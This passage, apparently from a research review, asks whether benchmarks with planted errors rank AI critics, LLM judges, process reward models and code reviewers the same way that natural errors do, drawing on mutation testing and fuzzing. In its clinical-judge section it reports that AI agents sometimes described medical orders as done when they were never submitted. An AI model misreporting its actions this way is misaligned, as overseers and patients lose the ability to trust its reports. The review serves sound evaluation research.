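Tsui presented each error in two ways. An "internal" error appears in the model's own unfinished response, as if the model had just written it. An "external" error appears in the user's message. The difference between the two gives what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

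$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on internal errors}}{\text{accuracy on external errors}}$$

The blind spot averages 64.5% across 14 open models that have no reasoning mode or had it switched off. The table shows the percentage of the time each model reached the right answer. The first three score columns are for internal errors.

| Model | SCLI5 (trivial) | GSM8K-SC (inserted) | PRM800K-SC (natural) | PRM800K-SC, external |
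|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5 | 39.9 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.8 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 78.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 97.6 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4 | 9.2 | 25.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.8 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.6 | 6.1 | 19.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0 | 58.0 | 15.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 57.6 |
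| phi-4 | 80.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 49.6 |

Rho is 0.66 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.89) between the models' ranking on GSM8K-SC, which has injected errors, and their ranking on PRM800K-SC, which has natural ones. Of the 91 pairs of models, 69 keep their order. The trivial set, which also has injected errors, has a lower rho with PRM800K-SC, 0.48. Its rho with GSM8K-SC is 0.70, so the two injected sets agree with each other about as well as GSM8K-SC agrees with PRM800K-SC.

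Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small raise the correlation because they come last on both mathematical sets, where they fix 2% or less of the errors. Without them, rho between GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC falls to 0.46.

Choosing the model that did best on inserted errors would be worse here than choosing one at random. Qwen2.5-72B leads by 16 points on the inserted errors in GSM8K-SC but fixes only 15.4% of the natural errors, 32.1 points below DeepSeek-V3. A model picked at random would be 27.5 points below DeepSeek-V3 on average. A shortlist of the top three models on GSM8K-SC would have included DeepSeek-V3 and avoided the loss.

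The changes in order follow model generations. All four Qwen3 models rank higher on PRM800K-SC than on GSM8K-SC, and all three older Qwen models rank lower. Qwen3's developers trained it to work both with and without extended reasoning, which may have taught it to recheck harder mathematics in particular, but these scores aren't enough to test that. Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the changes. When Tsui repeated the tests with more random sampling, the order of the models on each of the two mathematical sets stayed almost the same, with a rho of about 0.99 or higher.

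GSM8K-SC uses grade-school problems and PRM800K-SC uses competition problems, so the 0.66 may partly reflect difficulty as well as the origin of the errors. On ProcessBench, where all the errors were natural, the nine critics ranked in nearly the same order on grade-school and competition problems. This suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the 0.66, although those critics were different models doing a different task.

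Where the error appears in the conversation matters at least as much. On the same 448 natural errors, rho between the internal and external scores is only 0.48. Letting the models write answers up to four times as long raises it to 0.55. When the error moves into the user's message, Qwen3-32B goes from eleventh to fourth and Llama-3.3-70B from sixth to thirteenth. A critic normally reads somebody else's work, so the external scores are closer to measuring critique. Tsui publishes external scores for all 14 models only on PRM800K-SC, so they can't be used to make the same comparison between inserted and natural errors.

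The internal scores partly measure whether a model keeps writing after a wrong answer. Qwen3-14B corrects a quarter of the natural errors but almost none of the trivial ones, so its failures on the trivial errors can't be due to weak arithmetic. Adding "Wait" after the error raised the average score on PRM800K-SC from 20.0% to 50.4%. The models' ranking changed much less, with a rho of 0.88 between the scores with and without "Wait".

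Tsui also tested two closed models from Anthropic. With internal errors, Claude Sonnet 4 beats the older Claude 3.5 Haiku on natural errors by 57.6% to 8.0%. Sonnet also wins on the realistic inserted errors in GSM8K-SC, by 65.5% to 32.8%, but Haiku wins on the trivial set by 69.2% to 42.7%, so only the realistic set predicts which of the two does better on natural errors.

The errors in PRM800K-SC are natural, but the models being tested didn't make them. Tsui also took three small models' own errors from ProcessBench and showed each model its errors as if they were the user's work. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 9.9% of its own errors, Qwen2.5-7B 6.4% and Qwen2-7B 6.1%. On PRM800K-SC, with the errors presented in the same way, these models scored 18.1%, 57.6% and 65.8%, the opposite order. The differences between the models' scores on their own errors are within the margin of error, and each model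 faced different problems, so this is no evidence of a real reversal. But the two Qwen models scored far lower on their own errors than on PRM800K-SC, which shows that a high score on another model's mistakes is a poor guide to how well a model will check its own work.

### Six judges of clinical agents

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open models as judges of AI agents that retrieve laboratory results and place medical orders in electronic health records. The study started with 193 action sequences that had passed both an existing benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. A program then made 416 altered copies, each with one fault. The eight types of fault include a wrong patient, a tenfold dose error, a skipped laboratory test and a reported value that contradicts the record.

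The main score is the rate at which a judge flags faulty sequences minus the rate at which it flags their correct originals, so a judge gains nothing by flagging everything. The table shows results for judges that saw the agent's actions, the record system's responses and the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Paired score | Faults flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% |
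| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78% | 3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87% | 13% |

Ghafouri reports no judge scores on natural errors to compare with this ranking. Her study does show why the order might change. Rho between the paired score and the share of faults flagged is only 0.38, because some judges that catch many faults also raise many false alarms.

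False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of sequences were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. The same calculation for gpt-oss 20B gives about 40%, but its false-alarm rate is rounded, so the true figure could be between 32% and 59%. Although gpt-oss 20B ranks fifth of six on the injected faults, a hospital with rare errors and limited staff to check warnings might prefer it.

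The mix of faults is also artificial. Only three of the original benchmark's 300 tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more, and scripts instead of agents produced 32 of the 34 unmodified medication-order runs. In the agents' unmodified runs, the most common problems were missing laboratory checks, wrong orders and actions reported as done but never submitted. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma 3, missed four of the nine most dangerous overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

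Ghafouri applied the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker to all 1,260 unmodified runs. These two programs aren't critics in the sense used here, but they were given both kinds of error. The grader caught 91% of injected faults and the checker caught 71%. The grader missed all 38 cases of a skipped laboratory test, while the checker caught them all.

The grader showed a similar weakness on the natural runs. It accepted 587 of them, and the checker flagged nine of these. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the laboratory result it needed to decide this. The injected faults thus revealed a kind of error that the grader also misses in natural runs. They didn't show how common it was, since it made up 9% of the injected faults but appeared in only 1.5% of the accepted natural runs. Nobody labelled the natural runs independently, so they can't show which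 of the two programs detects more natural errors overall.

### Radiology reports

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that compare a radiology report with an expert's reference report. In one of its two datasets, RadEval, experts counted the errors of each type in three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays. The other, RaTE-Eval, has only an overall expert score for each report, so to study error types there, Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one to three false findings or remove one to three real ones. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible.

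The detailed results on injected errors cover one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with three prompts. Kendall's tau between the model's error counts and the true counts is 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing findings. On the errors that experts marked in RadEval, tau is between 0.52 and 0.59 for both types. Testing on injected errors therefore makes the model look more accurate. It also suggests that the model is worse with missing findings than with false ones, but that difference is barely visible on the expert-marked errors.

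The way the errors were made could explain much of the gap. GPT-4.1 was told to leave the rest of the report unchanged, so an altered report is nearly a copy of the reference and almost any difference is an error. An ordinary candidate report words everything differently, so the judge has to decide which differences matter. Experts can also miscount, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

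The order of the three prompts on false findings seems to be the same for injected and expert-marked errors. On injected errors, an existing prompt called GREEN scores 0.91, the new VERT prompt scores 0.89, and VERT with ten worked examples scores 0.87. Bologna and colleagues describe a similar slight decline on the expert-marked errors. These differences are too small to matter much, and three prompts for one model don't amount to a ranking of critics.

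More models have scores on the two sets of expert judgments, RadEval and RaTE-Eval, and their order does change between the two. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude agrees least with the experts on RadEval and most on RaTE-Eval, with either the GREEN or the VERT prompt. With VERT, its tau is 0.329 on RadEval and 0.453 on RaTE-Eval, while GPT-4.1 mini has 0.371 and 0.447. The gaps are small and there are only three models. Still, a change in order between injected and expert-marked errors would be hard to interpret when the order already differs between two sets of expert judgments.

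### Errors in scientific papers

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert errors into papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each model listed a paper's main claims and then altered the text so that one claim no longer held. The benchmark has 713 altered papers, 448 altered by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5. Human reviewers checked 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid.

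Five models each returned up to ten suspicious excerpts per paper, ranked by importance. A model gets credit for a paper if any excerpt matches a passage affected by the inserted error. The table shows the share of papers for which each model got credit, first counting only its top three excerpts and then counting all ten.

| Model | First three | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
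| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Xi and colleagues rank the models by a fitted score meant to correct for confounding factors, which gives the same order as the last column. With 713 papers, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 to 2.5 points, so the top two are clearly ahead of the other three, but the order within each group is uncertain. Gemini and Claude also swap places if only the first three excerpts count.

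The filter for easy errors may also affect the ranking. Xi and colleagues had each of the two models that wrote errors try to find its own, and discarded the ones it found. This removed about half of the errors that reached that stage. Gemini wrote 63% of the errors in the final benchmark, so on most of the papers it is tested on an error it has already missed once. This may partly explain why it ranks last. GPT-5 wrote the other 37%, which it had also missed, and still ranks first.

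The papers may also contain natural errors. A model that reports one gets no credit and uses up one of its ten excerpts. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce this problem, but a critic that is good at finding natural errors could still score lower because of it.

SPOT, a benchmark by Son and colleagues (2025), is the counterpart with natural errors. According to Xi and colleagues, it has 91 errors that people annotated in 83 papers, drawn from withdrawn preprints and from public comments on published work. Like the detected bugs in the CriticGPT study, these are errors that someone had already noticed. Xi and colleagues also point out that comments on papers can be mistaken and that withdrawn preprints may contain errors besides the stated one.

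Checking whether the FLAWS order holds for natural errors would require running the same five models on both benchmarks, with the same prompt and limit on excerpts. If the models found natural errors at about the rates in the table, 91 errors would probably be enough to detect the 19-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini, but would not be enough to detect the smaller gaps between models ranked next to each other.

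## What has software testing learned from planted faults?

Few studies of AI critics rank more than a dozen systems. Software engineers have asked for decades whether results on planted faults predict results on real ones, and they have far more data. They rank test suites, which are collections of small checks that run a program and compare its output with the expected result. Tools can generate thousands of suites, so researchers can compare many of them on both planted and real faults.

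In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a swapped operator or a deleted statement. A test suite catches a mutant if a test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches. Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of at least $50. Only a test with an order of exactly $50 will catch a mutant that changes "at least" to "more than", but almost any test will catch one that reverses the condition.

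Early results suggested that the method of planting faults matters. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. CriticGPT's testers likewise found the bugs that contractors inserted harder than natural ones. But only one program in the 2005 study had real faults. It had about 6,000 lines of code, and a later study of it found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

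### Mutants and real faults in the same code

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. They isolated each fix from unrelated changes, so the faulty and fixed versions differed only by the fault. They generated 230,000 mutants from the fixed versions, changing only the parts of the program that the fix had touched. This comparison is much cleaner than the one between PRMBench and ProcessBench, where the errors are in different solutions to different problems.

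Developers who fix a bug usually add a test that would have caught it. Just and colleagues compared 480 pairs of test suites, with and without such a test, and found that the test also caught additional mutants in 75% of the pairs. But some of these tests ran previously untested code, where even a weak test tends to catch mutants. Among the 258 tests that ran no previously untested code, 59% caught additional mutants. They caught two more on average, compared with 28 for the tests that did.

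For 95 of the 357 faults, the tests that exposed the fault caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined each one and concluded that better rules for making mutants would help with 32. In one, a programmer had called a function that finds the first dot in a name instead of the last, and a rule that swaps similar functions could produce the same mistake. They saw no suitable rule for the other 63. More than half of those were faults in the algorithm itself, which the developers had to modify or rewrite.

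Injected errors in mathematics probably have a similar gap. Editing a step in a correct solution leaves most of its approach intact, so it rarely produces a solution whose whole approach is wrong. Models do make such errors, and a benchmark built by editing correct solutions may be a poor test of which critics notice them.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 of the faults, some suites caught the fault and others missed it. The correlation between mutation score and catching the fault was usually moderate or strong. To rule out the effect of reaching more code, they compared suites only on mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that caught the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults. If one suite caught a fault and another missed it, the first had the higher mutation score roughly 66% to 81% of the time,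 depending on the program, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Larger suites catch more of everything

A suite with 1,000 tests will usually catch more mutants and more real faults than one with 100, even if its individual tests are no better. Just and colleagues did not control for suite size, but Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for it in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they pooled developers' tests with generated tests and drew 10,000 suites of random size, then another 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes.

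With size free to vary, most correlations between mutation score and catching the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. At a fixed size, they fell to about 0.05 to 0.20. The formula for a partial correlation shows how a third variable can have such a large effect. If $x$ is the mutation score, $y$ is real-fault detection and $z$ is size, the correlation that remains after accounting for size is

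$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with size (invented numbers). Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is then $0.06/0.36 = 0.17$.

Mutants were still useful for picking good suites. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores to random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs. The top suites were not significantly better for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. So benchmark scores can correlate weakly with performance on natural errors overall and still help identify strong performers.

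Much of the weakness seems to come from mutants that behave nothing like the real fault. Papadakis and colleagues measured how similarly each mutant and real fault responded to the same tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least half of the real faults had a mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. The mutation score averages over all mutants, so it mostly reflects the dissimilar ones. Selecting mutants better might predict real faults much better, but it requires some real faults to compare the mutants with.

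Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that suite size is not a confounder and that experimenters should not fix it artificially. Four of them had also worked on the 2014 study. In practice, thoroughness grows with size, and developers hardly ever have a large suite that catches few mutants or a small one that catches most of them. Randomly drawn suites of equal size are therefore unlike the suites developers choose between. They probably also have similar mutation scores, which alone would lower the correlation.

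But Chen and colleagues think the size of a test suite has to be taken into account. In their data, suites built to catch every mutant found more real faults than suites built to run every line, but they were also much larger. A developer with a limited budget needs to know whether the improvement came from using mutants or from running more tests.

### What to hold fixed for critics

A critic's general ability plays much the same role as the size of a test suite, since a stronger model tends to find more errors of every kind. Computing budget is an even closer match to suite size. Voting over eight of QwQ's answers, which is a bit like running more tests, raised its score on natural errors by 22 points.

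A critic can also catch more errors simply by flagging more steps, but the analogy with testing is weaker here. The researchers kept only tests that pass on the correct program, so extra tests could not raise false alarms, while a critic that flags more steps usually raises some.

A developer who can afford any critic wants the strongest one and has no reason to control for ability. Controlling for ability makes sense for someone choosing among critics of about the same price.

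The published scores allow only a crude version of this control. Across the nine critics with scores on both PRMBench and ProcessBench, rho falls from 0.83 to 0.78 when the partial-correlation formula is used to control for whether each critic is a PRM or a general model. This drop is much smaller than the one for test suites, but model type is a poor stand-in for ability.

### Fuzzers that find planted bugs and miss real ones

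A fuzzer looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzer developers need programs with known bugs to test their tools on, but real bugs with a known cause are scarce. LAVA, a widely used tool, plants bugs automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that hardly affect what the program does. It then adds code that corrupts memory when those bytes have a particular value.

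In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained real bugs listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. In the table, a bug counts as found if any fuzzer found it in any experiment.

| Program | Planted bugs | Planted bugs found | Real bugs | Real bugs found |
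|---|---|---|---|---|
| file (identifies file types) | 72 | 72 | 4 | 0 |
| SQLite (database) | 56 | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| tcpdump (reads network traffic) | 76 | 59 | 28 | 0 |

The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs in these programs and none of the 50 real ones. This is strong evidence that the planted bugs were easier to find. It can't show whether planted bugs rank fuzzers correctly, because all eight fuzzers tied at zero on the real bugs. A set of natural errors too hard for every critic would be equally useless for checking a benchmark's ranking of critics.

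Bundt and colleagues think location explains part of the gap. LAVA mostly plants bugs along the path the program takes on the sample input, so they tend to be close to code that fuzzers reach easily. Some bugs are also easy to find because of their trigger. In its simplest form, the planted code compares part of the input with a constant, and a fuzzer that collects constants from the program and tries them as input can find many such bugs. Similarly, the PRMBench step that begins "Incorrectly substitute" reveals the planted error in its wording.

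If only some fuzzers exploit such clues, the ranking will be less accurate. *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) compares QSYM, which analyses the conditions in a program to work out inputs that reach new code, with the older fuzzer AFL. QSYM found 82 times more planted bugs than AFL in a LAVA test set. For real bugs in a Google test set, QSYM's figure is only 26%, but it is unclear whether this is a share of AFL's total or of all the bugs. If it is a share of AFL's total, AFL found more real bugs and the ranking reverses; otherwise, the figure doesn't show which fuzzer found more.

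Görz, Mathis and colleagues apply mutation analysis to fuzzers because they expect tests that miss planted bugs (mutants) to miss real ones too. That may well be true even if catching planted bugs is only weak evidence that a tool will catch real ones. A planted-bug benchmark would then be better at ruling out weak tools than at choosing among good ones.

Fuzzer researchers also use code coverage, which is how much of a program a fuzzer runs, as an easy substitute for counting bugs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested ten fuzzers on 24 programs that had no planted bugs. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but the ranking of fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with the ranking by bugs found.

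### AI code reviewers

AI code reviewers count as critics here because they read a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, and comment on its problems. The CriticGPT study tested such critics on inserted bugs, while two benchmarks from 2026 use natural ones.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, started with real bugs and their fixes from SWE-Bench, the collection behind SWE-Bench Verified. They traced the lines that each fix removed to the pull request that had added them. They discarded bugs that did not trace to exactly one pull request, and bugs that a language model judged impossible to spot in review. This left 584 bugs, and they checked 174 of them by hand. The method seems to leave out many bugs of omission, such as a forgotten check, because a fix that only adds lines gives the researchers nothing to trace.

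A language model then compares each of the reviewer's comments with the known bug. A comment that points out a different real bug counts as a "valid suggestion" at best and lowers the reviewer's precision. Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each in a single pass and in a loop that looked again for missed bugs. They found that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs also produced more irrelevant or false comments.

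*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on problems that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. The models found 15% to 31% of the problems when shown only the changed code and a short summary. The top four had overall scores from 0.147 to 0.153, too close to separate, and the other four scored 0.113 or less.

CR-Bench and SWE-PRBench both contain natural errors, but of nearly opposite kinds. CR-Bench has bugs that got through review and needed fixing later, while SWE-PRBench has problems that reviewers caught. A model that imitates human reviewers well might do well on SWE-PRBench and poorly on CR-Bench, so model rankings on a benchmark with injected defects could agree with the rankings on only one of them.

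The CriticGPT study predates both models tested on CR-Bench, so its results on inserted bugs can't be compared with theirs. A comparison from a company that sells a review tool would be weak evidence because the company has a stake in the result. A better test would follow the design of Just and colleagues. Researchers could take the pull requests in CR-Bench, correct the known bug in each, plant a different one in the corrected code, and run the same reviewers on the original and planted versions.

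## When is an injected-error benchmark a valid proxy?

The builder of an injected-error benchmark chooses how many errors of each type to include. Natural errors come in a different mix, and that difference alone can reverse the ranking of two critics, even if every injected error is a perfect copy of a natural one.

### Changing the mix of errors

Suppose errors of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of a benchmark, and critic $c$ catches a share $d_{ck}$ of them. The critic's overall detection rate is

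$$D_c = \sum_k w_k\, d_{ck}$$

Take two invented critics. A catches 90% of calculation slips and 30% of missing justifications, while B catches 70% and 50%.

| Calculation slips | Missing justifications | A's detection rate | B's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 78% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 48% | 56% |

A benchmark that consists mostly of slips ranks A first, but someone whose models mostly skip justifications would be better off with B.

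A's lead over B is $\sum_k w_k \delta_k$, where $\delta_k = d_{Ak} - d_{Bk}$ is A's advantage on type $k$. If A is at least as good on every type, no term is negative, and B can't overtake A under any mix. If B is better on even one type, some mix puts B ahead. With two types, and A better on the first, the critics tie when the share of the first type is

$$w^* = \frac{-\delta_2}{\delta_1 - \delta_2} = \frac{20}{20 + 20} = 50\%$$

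With more than two types, there is no single crossing point, but there is a safe margin. Let $s$ be the share of the benchmark's errors that would have to change type to produce the natural mix. A's lead is certain to survive if

$$\sum_k w_k \delta_k > s\,\left(\max_k \delta_k - \min_k \delta_k\right)$$

In the example with 80% slips, A leads by 12 points overall, and its advantage ranges from +20 to -20 points depending on the error type. A therefore stays ahead as long as fewer than 30% of the errors change type. This test requires detection rates by type and a rough estimate of the natural mix, which usually means sorting a sample of natural errors by hand.

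The ranking of real critics also changes with the error type. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on planning puzzles. On PRMBench, the new version scores higher than the original overall (67.5 to 65.5), on redundant and circular steps (55.3 to 52.1), and on the four soundness types (72.3 to 71.0), but lower on the remaining three categories (60.2 to 75.5).

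PRMScore pools all the steps, so the small category of 165 correct solutions hardly affects it. If all nine categories counted equally, the original would win 68.3 to 64.5, assuming each group score is the plain average of its categories. PRMScore isn't a detection rate, so the formulas above don't apply to it exactly, but the winner here depends on how the categories are weighted.

### What reweighting cannot repair

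Let $v_k$ be the share of type $k$ among natural errors. The difference between a critic's detection rates on natural and injected errors has two parts:

$$D_c^{nat} - D_c^{inj} = \sum_k (v_k - w_k)\, d_{ck}^{inj} + \sum_k v_k \left(d_{ck}^{nat} - d_{ck}^{inj}\right)$$

Reweighting the benchmark removes the first sum, which comes from the mix of error types. It doesn't remove the second, which comes from injected errors being easier or harder to spot than natural errors of the same type. If this difference lowers every critic's detection rate by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But suppose critic A catches 95% of injected slips and 60% of natural ones, while critic B catches 90% and 75%. A benchmark made up only of injected slips would rank A first, but for a user whose errors are all slips, A would catch 15 percentage points fewer of them than B.

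The difficulty of natural errors also depends on which model makes them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used in reinforcement learning. In one of these studies, a checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the answers came from stronger models. An injected set has a fixed difficulty, so one that suits current models can be a poor match for the next generation.

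Editing can leave traces that reveal the error. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to write realistic errors. The resulting errors were often implausible or openly acknowledged as mistakes, like the PRMBench step that begins "Incorrectly substitute".

An easy way to look for such traces is to use a classifier that relies only on surface features of the text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes one that uses 27 features, such as sentence length and the rate of punctuation, and no words. It was designed to show how well machine-written text can be detected from these features alone. The same kind of classifier could be tested on a benchmark for critics to see whether it can tell altered steps from unaltered ones. Natural wrong steps may also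 look different from correct ones, for instance because they are longer, so the classifier should be run on natural errors for comparison.

Critics may not use a trace even when one exists. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examines synthetic data for reinforcement learning, including code with injected bugs. A classifier could detect which material was synthetic, but the trained models did not measurably rely on that signal. A benchmark builder who finds a trace could therefore reword the steps without changing the mathematics and see whether the critics' ranking changes.

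Some natural errors belong to types that nobody thought to inject. Suppose these make up a share $u$ of natural errors, and critic A leads critic B by 12 points on the rest. If B could lead by up to 100 points on the missing types, A is guaranteed to lead overall only while $u$ is below about 11%. If B could lead by at most 20 points on them, the limit rises to 37.5%.

The error types missing from an injected-error benchmark may well be the ones on which critics differ most. Pisano and Navigli read 100 cases and found that training process reward models on planning puzzles made them better at flagging errors in how a solution sets up the problem, such as invalid assumptions or unjustified constraints. Editing single steps rarely produces errors of this kind.

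Other injected "errors" are not errors. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) audits generated false answers and counts those that copy the true answer or contain only conversational filler. If a share $e$ of a benchmark's injected errors are harmless, a critic that flags one of them gets credit for a false alarm. A critic with a true detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ then has a measured detection rate of $(1-e)d + ef$. If 10% of the errors are harmless, a critic that flags 45% of correct work scores 4 percentage points higher than one that has the same $d$ but flags 5%. Comparing each altered text with its original would find the copies, but someone would have to read the texts to find the other cases.

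### False alarms on correct work

A detection rate doesn't measure how a critic judges correct work. Pisano and Navigli compare two PRMs that share a base model and were both trained on PRM800K. Its developers trained the first to classify steps as good or bad, and Pisano and Navigli trained the second to predict graded scores. The results below are for ProcessBench's OlympiadBench subset.

| Training objective | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
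|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |
| Graded scores | 48.4% | 56.0% | 52.0 |

The graded PRM locates far more of the errors, but it also rejects 31.3 percentage points more of the correct solutions. If every wrong verdict counts equally, it is the better choice only if more than 71% of the solutions contain an error. A different cut-off might close much of this gap.

A critic can catch nearly all injected errors and still be unusable because it rejects too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Their survey also describes a checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A false-alarm rate measured on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to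 the rate on hard ones.

The "correct" solutions in a benchmark may also contain natural errors that nobody noticed, and a critic that finds one loses points for a false alarm. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. PRMBench uses only solutions in which the labellers found no wrong step, so its share of wrong labels could be quite different.

### Critics trained on the same source or the same kind of error

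PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, which is also a popular training set for PRMs. A PRM's training data may therefore include the original version of a test solution, with every step labeled correct. This could help the PRM detect the altered step, or lead it to accept that step because it closely resembles one labeled correct in training. Either way, its score would be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar solutions.

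Pisano and Navigli therefore excluded every PRM trained on PRM800K, five of their ten models, from their PRMBench results. ProcessBench shares only some problems with PRM800K, so they deleted the shared problems from their own models' training data and tested all ten.

The five remaining PRMs rank in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, with one pair reversed (rho = 0.90). Pisano and Navigli give no PRMBench scores for the other five, so these results can't show whether excluding them improved the agreement. Exposure to PRM800K doesn't guarantee a high PRMScore, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B has a low one.

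Training a critic on the same kind of error that the benchmark uses can distort a ranking much more, even if the critic has never seen the test items. Pisano and Navigli used a program to generate good and bad moves in planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, and a planner to label each move exactly. They then compared PRMs trained with about a million of these moves to PRMs trained without them. The planning score below averages two tests, one of which uses a type of puzzle absent from the training data.

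| PRM | Planning F1 without planning data | With it | ProcessBench F1 without planning data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.7 | 91.2 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen trained on PRM800K | 40.2 | 85.8 | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama trained on PRM800K | 57.0 | 86.8 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 1.5 | 89.5 | 30.4 | 44.0 |

The training carries over to natural errors in mathematics, where the weakest PRM gains a useful 13.6 points, but the same PRM gains 88 points on the kind of error the program produces. After training on planning data, it ranks second of the ten PRMs on planning and eighth on ProcessBench.

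Excluding the PRMs trained on planning data doesn't bring the planning and ProcessBench rankings closer together. Rho between the two sets of scores is 0.39 for all ten PRMs and 0.37 for the six not trained on planning data. Planning puzzles are probably too different from mathematics for the exclusion to help much.

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to corrupt three to seven steps in explanations of medical predictions, and trained a critic to find them. Given one correct and one corrupted step, the critic would score the correct one higher about 98% of the time. The study also tested the trained critic on natural text.

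Li and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-70B write ten explanations for each of 300 patients, with no errors injected. The critic ranked the ten, and a language model judged whether the reasoning in each was sound. The critic's top choices passed 56.7% of the time, its second choices 60.3% and its last choices 42.3%. The average for all ten was 53.0%, so using the critic's top choice improved on the average by less than 4 percentage points.

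This comparison probably overstates the drop. The judge read only the explanation, so it could not detect claims that contradicted the patient's record, one of the errors the critic had learned to flag. Ten attempts by one model are also likely to be more alike than an explanation and its corrupted copy.

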